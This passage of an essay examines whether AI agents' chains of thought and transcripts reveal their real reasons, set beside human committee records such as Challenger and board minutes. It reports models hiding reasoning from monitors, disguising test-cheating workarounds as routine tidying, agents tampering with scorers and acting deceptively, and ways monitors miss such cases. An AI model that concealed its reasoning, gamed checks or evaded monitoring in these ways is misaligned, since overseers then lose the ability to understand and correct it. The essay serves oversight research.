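The simplest reason written reasoning may become less revealing is that models are getting better at working without it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, competition mathematics problems to answer with no chain of thought. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results with the institute's warning that Astra may have met some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. Even a much smaller gain would matter, because models could already choose between two suppliers without writing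 out their reasoning, and they are becoming able to make harder decisions that way.

In an example OpenAI published, researchers asked Astra which official people had known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else in its chain of thought. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and then gave the right answer. The older models given the same instruction wrote about the question anyway.

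A change of design could have a larger effect. A looped Transformer sends a token through the same layers several times before writing anything, so it can take more steps in a row silently. Press reports have said that Astra has a looped design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI has said only that it is quite confident that architecture isn't what made Astra better at controlling its chain of thought, which leaves open whether the design is looped.

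Some research models go further and reason entirely in internal numbers instead of text. According to Davies and Bearman, nobody has confirmed that a frontier model does this, although text is a bottleneck and a company that removed it might make its models faster and more capable.

In a group of agents, copies of one model could in principle send each other their activations instead of written messages, because they all compute in the same internal terms. A log of everything that passed between them would still be complete, but an investigator would find a few million numbers in it instead of a readable sentence about, for example, failure rates.

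### What OpenAI and Google disclose

In 2025 Korbak and about 40 colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model (TNW, 2026). OpenAI did publish results, reporting in the system card that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than Sol's.

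The tests behind this come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). A second model, the monitor, reads Astra's record and answers a question about it, such as whether a planted hint affected Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. *Monitoring Monitorability* compares monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything.

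Most of Astra's decline comes from writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, are more often empty or nearly empty, and leave out information the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap closed. This is what we would expect if Astra had simply stopped writing down reasoning it could now do silently.

Some of the gap between the written and the real reasoning remained. In a test that added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, almost exactly as in the supplier case. In coding tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as normal tidying of the code, while Sol said more openly that it was getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate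 concealment, and notes that the wording is consistent with motivated reasoning. A committee would be doing something similar if it justified a favor to an old friend as "continuity of supply".

However, the action-only monitor did better on Astra than on Sol, and in the health test this was because Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often. In Young's experiment, hardly any answers acknowledged a hint that the chain of thought had left out. Investigators may have to stop assuming, with each new model, that the private text is more honest than the public answer.

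OpenAI also instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, and Astra sometimes succeeded. But when OpenAI had it solve difficult mathematics problems on the side while writing code, a monitor that saw the whole record and was checking for unrelated mathematics always caught it. At least in OpenAI's own tests, influences that take long reasoning still seem to show up in the record.

How bad this is depends on the question. The passage of the card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* defines the decline as a drop in how much "incriminating information" about misbehavior the chain of thought contains. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company's findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. Those are fair points about danger, but they don't help someone who wants to know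 why Astra preferred one bid to another. That choice involves no misbehavior, and Astra can probably make it without writing anything.

Outsiders may also see less of the reasoning than OpenAI does. During its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute received summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the raw text, and found that up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing on long runs.

Google's disclosure about its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, is milder. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) calls monitoring Argon "more challenging compared to past models", as quoted by Davies and Bearman, but describes its chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Google also reports that Argon is no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling what it writes, after adjusting for text length. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report,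 Zvi Mowshowitz interprets it as showing that Argon can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. That drop in performance fits the working-memory argument.

The two companies' results can't be compared directly because they use different tests and settings. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports everything they consider necessary, although each item on their list has been reported by at least one company. Google's safety reports, for example, don't systematically cover faithfulness. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have the raw chains of thought and the relevant details of a model's architecture, because they can't otherwise tell whether the model still reasons through the text. They also observe that the bad publicity about Astra didn't stop OpenAI from releasing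 it.

### Following a habit back to training

A disposition that no agent writes down and no probe can find still has a cause. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not examine where the agents' readiness to cooperate had come from, because OpenAI's terms excluded training. Shortly before, METR had published what it thinks a full inquiry needs. As The Decoder describes METR's requirements, investigators would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also interview staff, use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind, and check whether particular stages of training had rewarded them. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behavior goes away.

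Removing training data to see what changes applies the same test to training as the replay of the supplier case. It is far more expensive, because each removal means training a model again, and it has the weakness of every replay that changes one thing at a time. If a model's tendency to use tables came from both a million ordinary documents and a slight preference among the people who graded its answers, removing either influence might change little. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

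Developers have sometimes linked a model's odd habit to how they trained it. The chain of thought of DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek had trained the model by reward alone, without first having it learn from worked examples, and Young cites it as an illustration of what can happen when the reward depends only on the answer. This was an easy case because the problem was visible throughout the model's output and DeepSeek knew exactly what it had done differently.

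Astra is a harder case. Earlier models could barely follow instructions about the form of their chain of thought, such as to write it in alternating capitals. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. OpenAI found that Astra's ability grew during the stage of training that rewards good answers, which had not happened with earlier models, and that the ability rose together with the ability to work without any written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the contents of the chain of thought. It still doesn't know why the ability grew, even though it had the weights, the training data and the people who ran the training. A court is unlikely to give B's lawyer that much access.

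### What would settle it

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments in which a single model answers one question at a time, and much of it comes from exam questions. These experiments don't test what happens when agents in an organization rely on each other's recommendations. Suppose a hint sways the pricing agent, which recommends A without mentioning the hint. The coordinating agent then picks A and writes, accurately, that it is following the pricing agent's recommendation. The coordinating agent's reasoning is faithful, but neither agent's written reasoning mentions the hint that led to the choice. A test of whether each agent is honest about its own inputs could catch the omission only at the pricing agent.

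A hint experiment on a whole firm of agents would therefore answer the question. Researchers would plant considerations whose effect they can measure by replay. Some should be trivial, like the order of a list, and some should take many steps to exploit, like a loophole in a discount schedule. The researchers would run the firm a few hundred times with and without each one, calculate the excess fraction, and count how many of the transcripts, read as a set, mention the influence anywhere. Training a preference into some of the agents would improve the experiment, because the researchers would then know the true answer for a disposition too. *Monitoring Monitorability* did something similar with single models, training simple ones to obscure their reasoning and confirming that its tests detected this.

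Someone outside the firm should read the transcripts without knowing what the researchers planted. Whoever reports the results should state which claim they support. Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about written reasoning state which links in the chain from computation to text to reader they tested and which they assumed. In most of the cases above, at least one link was assumed.

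Based on the evidence from single models, I would guess that the transcripts contain most of the loopholes and few of the list orders.

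## Whether anyone can read a record of that size

Even if an agent wrote down that it was exploiting a loophole, an investigator still has to find the passage. Wijk and colleagues describe the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack as "often many millions of tokens" long, without giving a total. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, they would total 6.5 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so reading everything once would take 325,000 hours, or some 160 working years of 2,000 hours.

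Even if a reader skipped nine-tenths of the record as repeated text, such as files that many agents opened, the rest would take 16 years to read at 250 words a minute. That is a speed for ordinary prose, not for the July agents' shorthand.

Some companies now produce text much faster than this. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each agent added 100,000 tokens an hour to its transcript, counting what it read as well as what it wrote, together they would add about 1,800 working years of reading every day. The 100,000 is an assumption, but a tenth of that rate would still add about 180 working years a day. Anthropic's own staff can't keep up even with their agents' output, which is much shorter than the full transcripts.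 Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all of it. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents.

Few questions require the whole record, though. In the invented supplier case, a coordinating agent and a dozen others chose between suppliers A and B. If each agent left a transcript of 400,000 tokens, B's lawyer could read all thirteen in 260 hours, or six and a half weeks, which is expensive but possible. The lawyer would learn much less from those transcripts if the choice came from a habit that shows up only across the firm's 500 purchases, and reading the transcripts for all 500 at the same rate would take 65 years.

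### Reading a sample

Reading a sample of the transcripts and generalizing works well for anything common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which researchers checked 6,390 transcripts from automated tests, many of them dozens of pages long, for problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. A modest sample would reveal most faults of that kind if they occurred in one run in twenty. The Hugging Face investigators had a model draw a random sample from 18.8 million non-message entries near the message board, and concluded that over 90 percent of the entries related to agents cheating on hacking tasks.

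Random sampling is a poor way to find rare evidence. If 10 of 100,000 transcripts contain the relevant evidence, an investigator who reads *n* transcripts at random has a chance of about 1 − (1 − *n*/100,000)¹⁰ of seeing at least one of the 10.

| Transcripts read at random | Chance of seeing any of the ten |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 6,700 | 50% |
| 26,000 | 95% |

At one hour per transcript, one person would need 13 years to read the transcripts in the last row. If each transcript were 5 million tokens long, reading even those in the first row would take 125 years.

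A random sample can also miss rare evidence. An investigator who reads 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts at random and finds no evidence can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 300 contain any. That might satisfy a regulator who wants to know whether a practice is widespread, but not a supplier whose contract depended on a single transcript that the sample missed.

### Searching for words and outcomes

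A good search greatly improves these odds. Suppose a keyword search narrows the 100,000 transcripts to 2,000 and keeps eight of the ten that matter. An investigator who reads 500 of the 2,000 at random has about a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one of the eight, compared with a 10 percent chance from reading twice as many without the search. But the investigator can't tell from the results that two are missing.

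How many relevant transcripts a search misses depends largely on whether agents could have avoided the text it looks for. OpenAI assembled the fullest set of Hugging Face transcripts by searching for part of the message board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. The search found agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, because an agent could hardly use the board without that text appearing in its transcript. It would have missed an agent that used only another board, which some agents had started about five hours earlier elsewhere in the same system.

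However, agents could choose how to describe what they were doing. When an agent had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, the others called it "poisoned", so an investigator searching for "cheat" or "fake" could miss a message that used only that word.

An investigator can also work back from an outcome, in this case the order placed with A, by tracing the messages that reached the coordinating agent to the agents that sent them, and then to the files those agents read. This is how a lawyer would cut the firm's record to thirteen transcripts. The method works well for finding orders and handoffs, but badly for finding omissions. One agent's summary of the safety report left out B's change of factory, and nothing in its message would make a reader suspicious. Someone had to compare the summary with the report to notice the gap. Working back from the order also wouldn't reveal a preference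 for the first-listed supplier, since no message passed it on.

### How lawyers search millions of pages

Lawyers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed, because companies in large lawsuits have to search huge collections for relevant documents. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well keyword search did this. Lawyers defending a company used it on about 40,000 documents, some 350,000 pages, and could keep revising their searches until they believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not returned and estimated that, on average, the lawyers had found about 20 percent of the relevant ones.

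The lawyers had reason to feel confident, since nearly four-fifths of what they retrieved was relevant. But they hadn't guessed all the ways people would describe the accident at issue in the suit, which some of those involved called an "unfortunate situation". The people with the most to lose may be the most likely to choose such words, so a keyword search can be least reliable for finding the most important documents.

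Later methods did better. Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011) compared reviewers who read every document with two teams that used software to select what people should read. One team's software learned from documents that people had already marked as relevant or not. The documents were emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

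| | Share of relevant documents found | Share of returned documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| People reading everything | 59% | 32% |
| People assisted by software | 77% | 85% |

People on the assisted teams read only 1.9 percent of the documents on average. Cormack had worked on one of the two systems, which calls for some caution, but the comparison used an outside evaluation run by a US government standards agency. If reading 1.9 percent of the 6.5 billion tokens were enough, it would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly six months for six investigators. Having a human read every page is not a perfect standard either, since the people who read everything missed two-fifths of the relevant documents.

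Language models have since taken over some of the judging too. In *Better Call GPT* (2024), Martin and colleagues compared models with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers at finding legal issues in contracts, using senior lawyers' answers as the standard. The models did as well or better and took seconds instead of hours.

These results suggest that software can help people find documents about the safety report, but they are weaker evidence that it can find out why the firm chose A. A reviewer can usually tell whether an email is relevant by reading it. Whether a message affected a decision depends on what the other agents knew and what they would have done without it.

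### Finding the step that mattered

Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this harder task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their test, Who&When, uses logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. Language models then tried to identify both from the logs. The best method identified the agent 53.5 percent of the time and the step 14.2 percent of the time.

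Missing data can't explain the low scores. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools of this kind assume full logs with every agent identified, which a complete transcript provides.

West and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, asked the model to infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction, and predict, without rerunning the system, whether the corrected run would have succeeded. This raised the share of logs in which the model found the decisive step from 17 to 47 percent for automatically generated systems, and from 12 to 29 percent for a system designed by hand.

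*AgentRx* (Barke et al., 2026) describes a program that looks for the critical step in a failed run. The program derives rules from the tool descriptions and the task's policies, then checks each step against them. A model uses the list of violations, with the evidence for each, to name the critical step. People had marked that step in 115 failed runs, and the program located it better than existing methods on database-like tasks, technical incidents and open-ended work on the web.

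The models in the 2025 studies are old by current standards, so newer ones may well score higher. But supplier B's case is probably harder than the tests. Every run in the tests had failed, so an error was known to exist, whereas the firm's purchase of A went through normally and may have broken no rule. The tests also assume that one step was decisive. If ten small steps settled the choice together, even a perfect reader would have no single step to name.

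Broader evaluations also give reasons for caution about having AI agents read the record. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR concluded that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, and often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Three months later, Wijk and colleagues cited that conclusion and reported that their own analysis agents had missed data and invented differences.

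### Who reads the readers

Speed is no longer the obstacle. By their last visit, the Hugging Face investigators could send models 400 million tokens a minute, ten times their original limit. At that rate, models could read 6.5 billion tokens once in about 16 minutes.

Such a pass produces more text by a model, and the doubts about whether an agent's stated reasons are its operative reasons apply to the analysis agent too. It may report that a certain passage led it to classify a motive as curiosity about the scorer, when the wording of its instructions made the difference. Wijk and colleagues' figure of at least 20 percent for agents interested in tampering came from a classifier that seems to have interpreted its criteria narrowly. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of interference with the scorer, came to around 50 percent, so a reader who received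 only one of the figures would get a very different picture depending on which it was.

The investigators' analysis agents often managed large nested trees of other agents. So an AI organization did much of the reading, and it left transcripts of its own. Anyone who wanted to know why it reached its conclusions could read those transcripts or have more agents read them, but then the same question would arise about those agents. Even the finished analysis was long. A person would need about 33 hours to read a thousand pages of it once, and the whole inquiry lasted six days.

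This regress is already part of ordinary practice. Mint reports that Anthropic's system for reviewing agents' work after the fact flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a human. A person therefore sees about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software screens out the rest. The system is meant to catch dangerous behavior, which is easier to recognize than the reason that actually drove a decision.

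Human organizations also rely on readers they can't fully check. A judge trusts a clerk's summary, and a board trusts its auditors. This trust is reasonable because someone can check part of the work with much less effort than it took to do. AI reviewers can meet this condition even when they are quite inaccurate. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, of which ten matter, suppose an AI reviewer flags nine of the ten but also 1 percent of the rest. That makes 1,009 flags, more than 99 percent of them false. A person who reads all 1,009 will still see nine of the ten transcripts that matter, whereas reading 1,000 at random gives only about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one.

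A person who reads the flagged transcripts can dismiss the thousand false alarms but will not find the tenth bad transcript, because it was never flagged. The replies to the regress succeed or fail mainly by how well they deal with that missed transcript.

### Asking a second model

One reply is to have models from different developers read the same record. If two models each miss 20 percent of the telling passages and their errors are unrelated, only 4 percent of those passages will escape both. But their errors probably are related, because the models learn from similar text and the same shorthand may confuse them all. If each still misses 20 percent, but half of those are passages that any model would miss, about 11 percent will escape both. In Li and colleagues' jury, three models unanimously accepted a false claim about a piece of code, though all three came from OpenAI rather than from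 different developers.

Comparing what two readers find can also help estimate how many passages both missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one model finds eight telling passages and another finds six, with four in common. The second model found half of the first one's passages, so it probably finds about half of all telling passages, and its six suggest a total of twelve. Together the models have found ten, so about two remain. If both models tend to find the same easy passages, however, the true total is higher than the estimate, so close agreement between two similar models may not mean they have found nearly everything.

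An independent reviewer may also be less capable. METR had agents carry out a hidden task alongside their assigned one while another model reviewed their actions. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the reviewer's accuracy in detecting the hidden task depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. An outsider investigating a leading company's newest agents might have to choose between that company's own model, which shares the agents' habits, and a weaker independent one. A strong model from a rival would avoid this choice, but the company would have to show a competitor its agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much raw reasoning the Hugging Face investigators could publish.

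### Checking against the source, and planting known cases

Another reply is to make analysis agents cite the exact passage behind every claim and have people check some of those passages. This is good at catching invented claims. If a person checks 100 claims chosen at random and finds all of them correct, the error rate is very probably below 3 percent. At half an hour per claim, that takes 50 hours, whatever the size of the record.

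Such checks were hard in the Hugging Face inquiry, where messages made little sense out of context. An accurate quotation can also mislead without context, since an agent's quoted hesitation may be the only hesitation in a million tokens of enthusiasm. A check should therefore cover the choice of passage as well as its accuracy, which takes longer.

Checks of this kind can't show what the analysis left out, because that requires someone who knows beforehand what is in the record. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that companies test their monitoring with synthetic transcripts of attacks and publish both the fraction that the system sends to human review and the fraction of those that the reviewers escalate. Separate figures would show whether the software or the reviewers missed the attacks.

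OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI gives this simpler test little weight because the employees may have noticed only obvious cases. Planted transcripts could have the same weakness. A company that plants crude attacks will get a misleadingly high score, so someone outside the company should write them. An auditor interested in the reasons for decisions rather than in attacks would plant a different kind of case, such as a purchase where replays had already shown that a discount loophole decided the outcome.

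### Logs that need less reading

The remaining option is to keep a log that software can query, so that nobody has to read much of it. For example, a query can find every large order that lacked an approval, without anyone having to trust a model's summary.

Structured logs help reveal even some dispositions. If each purchase has a row recording the bids, their order and the winner, anyone who thinks to check can use a spreadsheet to count how often the first-listed supplier won across 500 purchases, without opening any transcripts. The firm doesn't need to have foreseen the question, provided it kept the original bids, because an investigator can add a column for their layout years later.

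Structured logs are less help with a single decision. Nian and colleagues note in *Auditable Agents* that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer how one step depended on another. A firm could add a field for this. If the coordinating agent fills it in, the field contains a stated reason, with the same uncertainty about whether it was the real one. If software fills it in, it can list only what was available to the agent when it chose, which late in a long job might be hundreds of messages. That list would rule out a report no agent had opened, but it wouldn't distinguish a report that settled the matter from one the agent read and ignored.

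### A reading test with a fixed budget

Researchers could settle much of this by extending the hint experiment to a whole firm, planting considerations and using replays to find which ones made a difference. They would then give the record to outsiders who don't know what is in it, each with a fixed budget of perhaps 260 hours. Some outsiders would have only a search tool, some would have analysis agents, and some would have a structured log and analysis agents from a different developer.

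The researchers would score each outsider on how many operative reasons they named correctly and how many they made up. They should also vary the size of the record from thirteen transcripts to 1,300 to 100,000, while keeping the planted considerations the same. If the scores hardly fell as the record grew, the sceptics would have to drop their objection about size, but they could still doubt that the text contains the reasons. If the scores fell sharply above a few dozen transcripts, a complete log would mainly help people who already know where to look.

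The test should also include reasons that no transcript mentions. An outsider can find those only by counting or replaying, but an analysis agent may instead give a plausible reason from the text. Measuring how often this happens would help B's lawyer decide how far to trust an unchecked explanation.

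## What human committees leave on record and what they leave out

In a day or two, B's lawyer could read everything the human committee wrote down about its choice of supplier. But committee members leave a lot out of the record, some of it on purpose.

### What minutes are for

ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017), guidance from the professional body for company secretaries in Britain, says the purpose of minutes is to record "what was done, not what was said". ICSA wants minutes to give the reasons for a decision and enough context to show that the board acted properly. It advises against a verbatim record, which it thinks would bury the key points and discourage frank discussion. Some experienced secretaries told ICSA that drafting minutes often takes two or three times as long as the meeting.

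Boards take collective responsibility for their decisions, so secretaries have traditionally avoided recording who said what. Charities and public bodies have often attributed remarks, however, and the practice is changing in banking, where regulators use minutes to assess individual directors. In one specimen entry, the board agrees to a proposal after "considerable challenge around a, b, c and d", and Mr Z asks the secretary to note his dissent. An outsider can't tell which of the four issues led him to dissent, or which worried anyone else.

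Secretaries also write with later disputes in mind. In British law, a company's minutes are evidence of what happened at a board meeting unless someone proves otherwise. One respondent told ICSA that minutes should include the matters that supported a decision "in order to protect the directors from claims". The Governance Institute of Australia (2018) likewise expects directors to rely on minutes when they defend a position in court. So a reason in the minutes is one that the directors were content to approve, knowing that they might have to defend it. It may be the real reason, but if the committee made its decision partly to please the chair's old friend, no one would have suggested recording that.

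A 2019 joint statement by the Governance Institute of Australia and AICD, which represents company directors, recommends that minutes include "the broad reasons for decisions" but not each director's contribution. Some boards record even less. ICSA quotes a British parliamentary committee's 2016 complaint that one company's minutes were often too thin to show what had happened, and that some were missing.

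### What everyone at the table already knows

Even a recording of a committee meeting would omit part of the reasoning, because members rely on some tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that we can pick out a familiar face from a great many others but usually can't say how.

Committees often don't state premises that they could easily put into words. People in a meeting tend to explain only what they think the others don't know. If all seven members remember the winter when a flood closed supplier B's only factory, nobody needs to tell the story. One member remarks that B has a single site, the others nod, and the discussion moves on. A stranger listening to the recording would probably think the remark was minor, though it may have decided the vote.

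The lawyer could learn the story of the flood by asking any of the seven. The chair's sense of which suppliers are reliable, acquired over thirty years of dealing with them, would be harder to recover. The chair may judge suppliers better than chance without knowing which signs those judgments are based on.

Copies of the same model also share a lot that they needn't say, which is partly why the agents that attacked Hugging Face could follow each other's shorthand. But anything they learned after training reached them as text. If a flood had mattered to the firm's agents in this way, it would appear in the complete transcript.

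### Half an hour on mute

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Later that night the company's managers reversed the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster joint. All seven people aboard were killed.

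Thiokol's reversal of its advice against launching Challenger took place off the record, and the Rogers Commission later reconstructed it from testimony. The company's engineers had presented their concerns by telephone to NASA staff in Florida and Alabama, and recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the line stayed on mute for about half an hour.

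About ten engineers and four managers were in the room in Utah. Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. Roger Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot that had leaked past the O-rings on an earlier cold flight, and he also gave up. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then made the decision among themselves. When the call resumed, Joe Kilminster read the case for launching from a notepad. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

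Kilminster then faxed a signed recommendation to launch. A senior NASA official who saw the fax the next morning considered the matter settled. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch. The formal certificates and reviews for the flight made up several inches of paper, but none of it mentioned the O-ring problem.

The testimony established who was in the room and much of what they said, but left some important points open:

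- Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, admitted that he might have complained during the evening about having to wait until April to launch. He couldn't remember when, and thought that only people in Florida had heard him. If the managers in Utah heard it, it could have added to the pressure on them.
- Mason said that NASA's criticism had made little difference to him. Lund said that it had left Thiokol trying to prove that the booster would fail, whereas normally the company had to show that it was ready to fly.
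- Lund hadn't noticed this change at the time, and realized it only several days after the meeting.

A recording would have settled the first point but helped less with the others. If Lund's real reason was a change he hadn't noticed, he could not have stated it that night. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". It inferred this from the circumstances, since Mason and Lund remembered a calm, rational discussion of the engineering.

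### A second reading of the same papers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch in 1986, expecting to find misconduct, but concluded that the launch was a mistake by people who were following the rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls how she reached that conclusion from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators, and the transcripts of the public hearings. She told Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that Challenger was "the most well-recorded disaster ever". Her book took about nine years.

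Vaughan's main discovery was that the Commission had misread NASA's vocabulary. The shuttle's boosters had been under a "launch constraint" since 1985, and Mulloy had waived it before each flight. The commissioners took "waive" to mean ignore. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review. Richard Feynman, one of the commissioners, was shocked to see "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but NASA's procedures required the phrase, and it appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. When Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, he was using an official category that covered more than 700 parts.

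Nobody at NASA would have explained terms such as "acceptable risk" in a meeting, so recordings of the meetings would not have prevented the misreading. The archive did contain a document explaining that term, which Vaughan says she found by accident. The Commission had to finish in three months, and its members searched the documents by keyword, which separated the passages they found from their context. Vaughan also found that only seven of the fifteen working engineers on the call had testified, and all seven had opposed the launch. Boisjoly had testified that nobody in the room in Utah spoke in favor of launching. His testimony and Vaughan's finding could both be true, since the call linked three sites.

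In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers together accepted slightly more O-ring damage after each successful flight, until flying with it seemed normal. She calls this the normalization of deviance. By 1986 it was a habit of the organization that nobody had decided on, much as none of the agents decided to prefer tables. Vaughan argues that the participants treated the cold the same way on the night before the Challenger launch.

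Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly disputed her conclusions, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is limited support, because the managers had a reason to prefer a story of honest error to one of misconduct. Her reading of the vocabulary is more secure than her account of why Thiokol changed its mind, because it rests on documents that anyone can check. The two accounts of that change may be compatible. The managers could have accepted the burden of proving that the launch was unsafe because they wanted to please a customer.

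Her readers at NASA and Thiokol also learned from the draft. No one had ever brought together the participants from the three sites to compare what they knew, so each knew only what had happened in their own room and what others had said on the line. An investigator with complete transcripts of three groups of agents could make that comparison immediately.

### Decisions outside the committee

Minutes don't help if the real discussion happens elsewhere. In 2004 a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's weapons and how the government had used it. It reported that a small group of ministers, officials and officers had met some 25 times between April 2002 and the invasion, and that these meetings had been the real framework for decisions. It also reported that the Cabinet committee responsible for such matters hadn't met, and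 that officials had written good papers that the Cabinet never discussed.

*Book launch* (Hennessy, 2004), a lecture by a historian of British government, focuses on the closing paragraph of the Butler review, which criticizes the "informality and circumscribed character" of the procedures Butler had seen. Butler worried mainly about the quality of judgment, but the same habits also left a gap in the record. The Cabinet Office's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that the prime minister fully accepted Butler's conclusions.

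The Iraq Inquiry argued that a working Cabinet committee could have brought in ministers with no departmental stake in the policy, including Robin Cook, whose colleagues knew he had concerns about it. That would also have helped anyone trying to understand the reasons for the policy afterward. A skeptic in the room makes close allies state and defend shared assumptions they could otherwise leave unsaid, and a secretary can then record them.

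### When members explain themselves

If a committee's papers don't give the reasons for a decision, a researcher can ask the members. How much this helps depends on whether the members know why they made their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't know this.

In one study, 52 passersby at a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row.

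| Position, left to right | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| First | 12% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 31% |
| Fourth | 40% |

No one mentioned position when giving their reasons, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The coordinating agent in the invented replays also chose by the order of the list but gave other reasons in writing. Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer such questions with a plausible theory about why anyone would make that choice, which only sometimes happens to be right.

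In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent counting those who said later that they had suspected something. Otherwise, they explained the choice, sometimes citing features that only the wrong face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

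The effect also occurs with moral opinions. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements the participants had already rated. When participants went back over their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements. Similarly, if B's lawyer showed a committee member the minute about the safety report, the member might sincerely explain why safety had mattered so much, even if they had voted for A because of its delivery times.

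Critics have questioned both lines of research. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that people at the stocking table may have compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse. Their judgments of quality would then have decided the choice, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of those judgments. People may sometimes go along with a swapped photograph out of politeness. And the ability to invent reasons for a choice they didn't make doesn't show that people are wrong about their reasons for the choices they did make.

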